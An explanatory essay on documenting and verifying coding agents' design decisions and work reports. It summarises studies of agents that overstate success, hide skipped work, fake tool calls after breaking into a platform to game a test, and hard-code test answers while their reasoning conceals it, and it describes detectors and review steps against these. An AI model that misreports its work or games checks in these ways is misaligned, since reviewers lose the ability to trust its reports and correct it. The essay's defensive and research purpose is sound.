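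Privacy is a stronger objection to logs than length. To build SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues downloaded full transcripts, including prompts, reasoning and tool results, from public repositories that used a session-capture tool. Anyone else could have downloaded the same files. Logs also take up space, so Bhave and colleagues suggest keeping recent ones in full and compressing or simplifying older ones. But they warn that AI-written summaries of their logs obscured how the agent had made its decisions.

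For the exchange-rate service, a comment beside the 60-minute setting could read "default, no alternative considered", because anyone changing the number will see it there. The separate copies affect every price, so they belong in a decision record. The commit message can hold the rest of the disclosure, and a link to the session log can help someone investigating a fault.

### Tools that attach sessions to commits

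Entire, the company of former GitHub chief executive Thomas Dohmke, makes the tool that the SWE-chat researchers searched for. The tool saves the session log when someone commits and adds an ID to the commit message. The log goes to a separate branch, or to a private repository if the team prefers. According to Entire's *Checkpoints*, if that repository is unreachable, the code still goes through and the log stays on the developer's machine. GitLab's squash merges, which combine several commits into one, drop the ID by default. A team that depends on these logs therefore needs a merge check for them as well.

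Git AI links each line of code to the session that produced it. It stores the links in git notes, which attach text to a commit without changing it. The sessions stay outside git. con/serve's *git-memento* describes a similar tool that puts the whole conversation in the notes and can require it before a merge. However, git doesn't download notes by default, so a colleague who clones the project may not have them.

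Links to sessions have also proved fragile. Rewriting or combining commits creates new commits, and the notes stay attached to the old ones unless software moves them. The *Changelog* for Git AI, which is now part of OpenAI, lists many fixes for lost links, along with a new storage option for projects so busy that git sometimes dropped the notes. On Git AI's hosted platform, only the person who created a session can read the raw transcript, which protects privacy but can leave a maintainer with a link they can't open.

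There is no settled common format. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes one that records which lines came from which model, with an optional link to the conversation. It has no field for reasons and leaves storage to each tool. The proposal appeared in January 2026 as version 0.1.0 and was still at that version in late November. Cognition (2026), the maker of Devin, supports it and points out that linking to the conversation helps keep personal data out of the record. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks (*Agent Trace*, 2026) reported early interest from teams and rated the format "Assess".

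The February 2026 draft *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) combines the origin of each file with a replayable record of the session. The record includes entries for reasoning, though most commercial models would supply only a summary for these.

### Why people stopped keeping records

Designers tried to preserve their reasons long before coding agents existed. In 1970, Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed issue-based information systems, in which a group records each issue, the positions people take on it, and the arguments for and against each position. In 1991, Allan MacLean and colleagues published a related notation called Questions, Options and Criteria. For the exchange rate, the question might be where the service keeps its copy, and the options would be four separate copies or one shared cache. The criteria would include "all customers see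 the same price", which supports the shared cache, and "few parts that can break", which supports separate copies.

Michael Nygard's 2011 post for Cognitect popularized the much simpler decision record, but even these records proved hard to keep up. Gupta, Feitosa and Dhar (2026), in *Context Matters*, blame incentives, since the person who writes a record does the work and later maintainers get most of the benefit. They cite a study of more than 900 repositories with decision records, which found that about half the repositories had fewer than five records.

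Agents can write a record in seconds, so the effort of writing one no longer seems to be an obstacle. Osmani (2024), in *Automated Decision Logs in AI-Assisted Coding*, proposed having the agent keep a file of what it did and why, and told developers to review it regularly. *Lore* acknowledges that the effort then shifts from writing to review, and that people may approve poor entries without reading them.

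The shift could create a lot of review work. In the collection used by *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* (2025), the median human-written record had a body of about 220 words. If agents wrote ten records of that length a day, the team would have about 2,200 words to read and check against the code each day. Agents also tend to make records longer. *Coding Agents Love Decision Records* (Davidson, 2026) describes agents that turned small details into rules and added amendments explaining why the amendments existed.

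Coding agents can write records with little effort, but keeping those records doesn't yet seem common, judging by saved plans. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 GitHub repositories for plans in the folders that three coding tools use. They found 85, in ten repositories. Salesforce developers had saved 66 of them in one project, and one person had contributed 64 of those. Only seven of the 85 were revised. The search missed plans saved elsewhere, so the true number is certainly higher, and the practice is still new. But most of the plans they found concentrated on what to do and where, and only 21 had a section on design constraints or decisions.

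### Tests of records written by models

Gupta and colleagues ran the largest recent test of model-written records. They took more than 4,500 records from 750 repositories and asked four models to write each one from its title, with or without earlier records from the same project. They scored the results by similarity to what people had written.

Every model did better when given earlier records, and the three to five most recent ones worked about as well as the full history. Without any earlier records, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about twice as much as people did. With the last three, its records were closer in length to those people wrote, and its score for matching wording rose from 0.019 to 0.087 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

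A team can't use these scores to decide whether to trust an agent's record. The models saw neither the code nor the discussion behind the decision, so they had to guess the reasons from the title and the project's habits. A guess that resembles the human text scores well even if it is wrong, and the researchers note that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better documentation. Nobody seems to have tested the most relevant case, in which an agent records its own decision and someone compares the record with what led to that decision.

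Models may be more useful for checking whether code still follows a record. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) used one model to look for violations of 980 decision records and three others to check its reasoning. The models were accurate when the decision was explicit and visible in the code, but couldn't replace experts for other decisions. For example, a model could probably detect that a new feature bypasses the shared cache, but not whether the provider's contract still limits calls, because that information isn't in the code.

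### When a recorded reason is wrong

A wrong reason in a decision record can do more harm than a missing one, because the next agent may treat it as a rule. Davidson saw this happen with a record that was merely out of date. It still described an old way of organizing storage as mandatory, so the agent followed it throughout a new feature. The agent added another layer of code to make the two fit and never mentioned the mismatch.

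An invented reason could have the same effect. Suppose the agent that built the exchange-rate cache wrote "60 minutes, to stay within the provider's call limit", although it had never looked for a limit and none exists. A year later, a developer asks another agent for fresher prices. That agent may refuse to shorten the interval, or may build a complicated workaround. If it then cites the limit in its own record, a reader will find two records that agree on a limit that doesn't exist.

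Merging code doesn't show that the reason given for it is true. Guo's system shares only sessions whose code has reached the main branch, and treats the review, tests and merge as outside verification. But a reviewer can correctly approve the 60-minute cache because the code works, without asking about the call limit.

Davidson instructs agents to treat accepted records as binding, proposed ones only as context, and superseded ones as history. If a task conflicts with an accepted record, the agent must stop and discuss which should change. A team could add a rule that only a person can mark a record as accepted, and only after checking both the decision and the reason for it. The invented call limit would then remain a proposal, which the second agent could question.

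## Checking the account against the record

Anyone who marks an agent's record as accepted is vouching for it, so they need a way to find out whether it is true. They can check some of it against the action log, but the log doesn't record why the agent made a choice, and an agent can describe its work accurately and still draw a false conclusion from it.

### False claims in real work reports

The best figures on how often these reports are unfaithful come from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). They picked 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, took one report from each session that had one, and kept the 435 that were accounts of work. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool results before it, and another verified the verdicts. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it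 went beyond what they established. The lack of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) had at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 had three or more.

To learn what such claims look like, the researchers used a separate sample of 339 false claims that agents had admitted or corrected after a user challenged them. They found these claims through the episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as false reports by agents about their own work.

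| Type of error | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", although the agent had missed some of the page's controls |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | "Pending todos: 6 → 14", although four new files had brought the total to ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent named one audio component as the cause of silence, although nothing had isolated it |
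| Evidence from the wrong source, object or version | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", although the health check had run on an older version |

A few claims fall under more than one type. In most of these cases the agent had done real work, which made the false part harder to see. One agent had to update a pull request with conflicts. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests (all passed), pushed a branch and reported "Done." But the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork (a separate copy of the project), and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent's next push also went to the wrong repository, and it found the fork only after investigating further.

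Another agent rebuilt a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode and tested it with a mock client, a stand-in for OpenCode's real services. In that test, the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that it should now start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead have written that the plugin starts on its own with a mock client, and that startup in OpenCode remains to be checked. The exchange-rate service's 42 tests have the same weakness because they also run against a stand-in that always answers.

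The 339 claims are all errors that a user noticed and the agent conceded, so they show what goes wrong but not how often. Obvious failures, such as a plugin that hangs, are probably overrepresented. The 435 reports were selected at random, whether or not anyone had noticed an error, so they are a better guide to frequency. However, they come from public projects whose developers chose to log their sessions, and the researchers don't claim that the 37.24% holds even for SWE-chat as a whole. The true share in the sample could also be higher, because some claims remained unresolved for lack of evidence. Combining the two samples would not show that 69.3% of the false claims in ordinary reports overstate success.

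After a user challenged a false claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.57 minutes, so a few long cases pull the average up. Users were dissatisfied in 40.28% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.90% in other sessions.

### Finding false claims automatically

Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the record of the session up to that point, but nothing that happened afterwards, such as a user's complaint. It then works in three steps:

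1. It picks out the claims in the report that someone could check.
2. It compares each claim with the records, looking for the four types of error in the table above. For a claim that the tests passed, this could mean asking whether they ran on the right version and how much they covered.
3. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, and gives the passage, the evidence and its reasons.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and records with one question: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods on 2,356 claims. The paper gives only rates, but the counts follow from them:

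| Method | Unfaithful claims found, of 484 | False alarms, among 1,872 faithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 (86.98%) | 42 |
| Plain question | 289 (59.71%) | 78 |

FaithDetector therefore found more of the errors with fewer false alarms. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scroll, but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this error, but asking the plain question didn't.

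A typical false alarm occurs when FaithDetector requires too much proof. One agent reported that the command `npm install` had generated a file called `package-lock.json`. The log showed that the file was absent before the command and that the command, which normally creates this file, succeeded. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards. A false alarm like this takes a reviewer a few seconds, which seems worthwhile for finding 132 more false claims.

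The results may somewhat overstate how well FaithDetector works. The same researchers built the detector and wrote the answers they scored it against, and they acknowledge that the detector and the answers may share errors. The comparison also doesn't show how much the four error types contributed, because FaithDetector differed from the plain question in other ways. A team might get part of the benefit just by asking for a verdict on every claim.

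FaithDetector also needs the full log, so a reviewer who has only the pull request can't run it. Such a check is best run on the developer's machine, or wherever the agent ran, before the report goes out.

A bigger limitation for disclosure is that the detector checks only what a report contains. Every claim in the exchange-rate agent's original report is true, so the detector would have nothing to flag, even though the report omits that customers can see different prices. Training agents to avoid false claims could even make omissions more common, because the safest way to avoid a false claim is to say less. Yang and colleagues therefore propose that evaluations include an over-hedged report, in which the agent withdraws claims it could have supported, and score it lower than an accurate one.

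### Claims of success and admissions of failure

A reviewer can save time by checking claims of success more closely than admissions of failure. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build new agents or improve existing ones, then compared 61 final reports with what the agents had done and delivered. In 40 of the reports, the agents claimed that the work was complete, and the records contradicted nine of these claims. In the other 21, the agents admitted that the work was partly finished or had failed, and the records contradicted none of these admissions. An agent has little to gain from inventing a failure, though with only 21 admissions, the true error rate could still be above 10%.

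In one of the nine reports, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program's output on two trial cases, but it had never run the version it delivered. A reviewer can catch this by checking whether the agent edited the code after the last test, which doesn't require understanding the program.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, also counted an agent's silence about a gap as misleading, which makes their study more relevant to decisions left out of an agent's account. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as auditing a billing service for security problems, and to report the scope of the review. A file counted as covered if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's context. Even by that standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those runs the agent claimed a complete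 review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

Agents that falsely claimed to have done a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. These rates won't apply to everyday tasks, because the researchers made the reviews demanding after simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims.

Reporting also varies between products. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave 14 combinations of model and harness six small tasks, three times each. A script looked for three faults: claiming that tests passed without running any, running a destructive command without mentioning it, and editing files and then saying almost nothing. Gemini CLI showed one of these faults in 5 of its 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most of the others showed none. Three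 runs per task are too few to rank the combinations, but the check costs about two dollars per combination, so a team could repeat it on its own agent after every update.

Vendors have begun to publish their own figures in system cards, the reports they release with new models. The agency Digital Applied (2026) describes a test in Anthropic's card from June 2026, in which models had to summarize a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

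That is a large improvement, but it doesn't mean that Fable 5's reports are 95% reliable. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, the same model misled the user in 40 of the 53 reviews it left incomplete. The two evaluations measure different things. A failed test is visible in the session, whereas an agent that skipped some files has to work out what it didn't do. Design decisions are probably more like the skipped files in this respect.

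Progress isn't steady either. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often complies with system prompts that instruct it to lie.

### Actions, assumptions and reasons

A disclosure contains claims about what the agent did, what it assumed and why it chose one design over another. A reviewer needs a different source to check each kind of claim.

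Claims about actions are the easiest to check, because the evidence is in the log. If the agent writes "All 42 tests pass", the reviewer can find the test command, read its result and confirm that no edits came later. The reviewer still has to judge what the tests established. In most of the errors that users caught in Yang and colleagues' sample, the agent had taken the action it reported but exaggerated what it showed.

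The log is good evidence only if the agent can't alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR into agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to game a security test. Some of these agents expected the scorer to inspect their logs, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. This case was extreme, but it is a reason for the harness to store the log where the agent can't edit it.

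For an assumption, the log can show only whether the agent checked it. Whether it is true depends on something else:

- The code or its settings can confirm that the service runs as four processes.
- The provider's contract can confirm that it allows 10 calls an hour.
- Only someone responsible for pricing can say whether a customer may pay a rate that is 90 minutes old.

An assumption can also come from the developer. In some of Parikh's tasks, a simulated user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six of its replies, and Claude Code never did. So if a developer says "the provider never goes down" and the agent writes code that relies on this, a reviewer can't infer from the agent's silence that the documentation supports the claim.

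If an assumption is doubtful, the reviewer needs to know what depends on it. The structured rationales proposed by Murphy and colleagues let a user trace a doubt about one item through the rest of the argument. For example, if the provider's timestamps are unreliable, the claim that no customer pays a rate more than 90 minutes old fails, but the claim that all four processes share one cache is unaffected.

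An agent's stated reasons are the hardest part of its account to check, because neither the log nor a full reasoning trace reliably shows why it made a choice. Two quick checks can still expose some bad reasons.

The first check is whether the agent could have known the reason when it made the choice. Suppose it writes "60 minutes, to stay within the provider's call limit". If it opened the provider's contract only after writing the code, and nobody had told it about the limit, the limit can't be why it chose 60, though it may still be a good reason to keep the number. *TraceCoder* (2026) proposes a database that would make such checks easier by recording which test failure prompted each code change. This would help with repairs, but not with choices like the 60 minutes, which no failed test prompted.

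A reviewer can also ask whether the reason favors the choice over the obvious alternatives. A limit of 10 calls an hour rules out refreshing every 5 minutes. But refreshing every 30 minutes would mean 8 calls an hour, so the limit doesn't explain why the agent chose 60 minutes rather than 30.

### Testing a reason by changing the conditions

A reason that passes both checks may still be made up. A team can test it further by changing the fact the agent cited, running the task again several times and seeing whether the agent's choice changes.

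Suppose the project's notes contain the limit of 10 calls an hour, and the agent read them before it wrote the cache. The team restores the project to its state before the change. Using the same model and harness, it runs the original request 20 times with the notes unchanged and 20 times with the limit in the notes raised to 1,000 calls an hour. The higher limit would let each process refresh the rate every minute. In 20 more runs, the team keeps the limit at 10 and changes an irrelevant detail, such as the provider's postal address, to see how much the results vary when nothing important has changed.

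The table gives two invented outcomes:

| Project notes | Runs that chose 60 minutes, outcome A | Runs that chose 60 minutes, outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 10 calls an hour | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Limit of 1,000 calls an hour | 5 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Limit of 10, different postal address | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

In outcome A, the limit clearly influences the agent. A difference as large as 18 against 5 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 such experiments. In outcome B, the agent chooses 60 minutes almost regardless of the limit, so 60 is probably its default, and it probably came up with the stated reason afterward.

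Even outcome A doesn't prove that the limit was the reason in the original run. The test measures what the agent tends to do, so a team can only infer what it did on one occasion. Five of 20 agents chose 60 minutes when the limit no longer mattered. If the same proportion applies under the real limit, about 5 of the 18 runs that chose 60 minutes would have done so without it, and the original run may have been one of them.

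Outcome B can also mislead, because the agent may have had two reasons, each sufficient on its own. For example, if the notes also said that hourly rates were accurate enough, the agent could have considered the call limit and still chosen 60 after the limit changed. To rule this out, the team would have to remove both reasons together.

Agents vary from run to run, so a small test provides very little evidence. If the team had run each version five times and found 60 minutes in 4 runs of the first and 2 of the second, a gap at least that large would appear about half the time by chance alone. Twenty runs of each are enough to detect a strong influence but can easily miss a moderate one, since a drop from 18 runs to 13 wouldn't be statistically significant (p = 0.13).

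The 60 runs in this example would cost about $38 at $0.64 each, which is what GPT-5.6-Luna cost per task in Wang and Zhang's experiment. That covers testing one reason for one choice, but not the work of preparing the altered notes and reading the results. For a longer task, the team could save the session just before the choice and restart from there, as Woolford and Suzuki did in their compaction study. That works only if the agent hasn't yet read the fact to be altered.

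For most choices, deciding again takes less work than finding out why the agent decided as it did. If the pricing team says that rates must be under 30 minutes old, nobody needs to know why the agent chose 60. The test makes more sense for a habit that affects many changes, such as when an agent keeps rejecting shared caches and always gives the same reason.

### Tests of this kind on code

No published study seems to have tested a coding agent's stated reason for a design decision in this way. Two experiments described earlier come close. One removed an outdated test command from an instruction file, the other changed the existing code that agents could copy, and both sharply changed the agents' behavior. But the researchers chose which influences to test, rather than testing the reasons the agents gave.

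Other researchers have altered a model's reasoning instead of the task. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested 12 open models on 7,186 problems, 861 of them in code generation. They put a flawed line of reasoning at the start of the model's thinking, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. The model passed only if its later reasoning or its answer changed in response, and if neither the original nor the altered output contained an unexplained change of position. The models failed in 49.7% of cases, and the failures were concentrated in areas such as mathematics and code.

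Most failures were inconsistencies. A model that silently corrects the planted mistake and writes working code fails this test because its reasoning no longer explains its answer. A reviewer who relied on that reasoning would be misled, even though the code was fine. Han and colleagues had difficulty applying the method to commercial models, partly because vendors protect reasoning traces against editing. A team using a commercial agent can therefore change the facts in its project but not the agent's reasoning trace.

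*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives an example of an unfaithful trace in code. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a small model often passed the visible tests by storing the expected answers in a lookup table, while its reasoning contained only generic remarks about debugging. Changes to the training made the model mention the table more often. They didn't necessarily stop the cheating, but a reader of the trace would have been more likely to notice it.

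A high score on such a test doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) reports that several systems that explained code scored 0.978 on a counterfactual swap test, which measures an explanation's influence by swapping it for another, but the researchers found the explanations unusable when they read them. So even if the reason given for the exchange-rate cache passes the changed-conditions test, a person still needs to read it.

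### A second model as checker

Few reviewers will read a long log, so the obvious solution is to have another model read it. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) had a model review whole sessions in which agents worked on Java projects with a simulated user. Each review had to cite evidence from the session. Of the 32 reviews for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 7 flagged unreliable testing or reporting, including final reports of passing tests when the log showed failed checks. The result is encouraging, but the team hasn't formally compared the model's reviews with human ones, and the team's own agent ranked first.

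The study also measured whether models favor agents built on their own vendor's model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each compared their own sessions with the other's. In 18% of 157 comparisons, each judge preferred its own vendor's agent, while in only 5% each preferred the other vendor's. Half of the net bias came from ratings of how pleasant the agent was to work with, but it also appeared in ratings of tool use, which ought to be more objective. The bias didn't change the overall winner, since both judges preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average.

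Shared assumptions, such as the idea that 60 minutes is a normal setting, are a more serious problem than favoritism. A checker from another vendor should help, as in paddo's logs, but models from different vendors were trained on much of the same public code. Agreement between two checkers also proves little on its own, since, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, two graders that approve everything agree 100% of the time.

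Adding agents also doesn't make reports more honest. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of the review to helper agents, the reviews covered more files. But 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete misled the user, depending on the model. Anthropic acknowledges in a system card that Claude Opus 5 can pass on its helpers' claims without verifying them.

A checking model should get the log and a list of specific claims, because if asked for an overall verdict, it may rely too much on how confident the report sounds. The team can test the checker on old reports with known errors. If ten of them say "All 42 tests pass" when a test failed, and the checker catches only six, a person still needs to look at the test output. For assumptions that depend on the business, such as how old a price is allowed to be, the checker has no better source than the coding agent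 did.

### A review in ten minutes

Yang and colleagues recommend checking reports routinely, even when nothing looks suspicious, and concentrating on claims that determine what gets merged or deployed. The order below follows that advice but is untested. It assumes that the reviewer has the disclosure, the diff and the log.

1. **Minute 1: look for missing answers.** Compare the disclosure with the team's standard questions. If the agent hasn't explained what happens when the rate provider fails, ask now, so that the answer can arrive while you do the rest.
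2. **Minute 2: match the evidence to the code.** Make sure that the changes are on the branch the pull request tracks, and that the last test run came after the last edit.
3. **Minutes 3 and 4: check the most important claim of success.** Read the test output itself and find out what the tests replaced with stand-ins. Admissions such as "outages not tested" can wait, since they are less likely to be false.
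4. **Minutes 5 to 7: check the assumption that would cost the most if it were wrong.** Open the settings file to confirm the four processes. If the assumption is about what customers may pay, ask the person responsible for pricing.
5. **Minutes 8 and 9: check the reasons that a maintainer will rely on.** See whether the agent had read the call limit before it chose 60 minutes, and whether the limit really favors 60. If either answer is no, change the entry to "reason not confirmed".
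6. **Minute 10: decide.** If the open questions concern something easy to reverse, merge the change and record them. If a customer could pay the wrong price before anyone answers, don't merge it yet.
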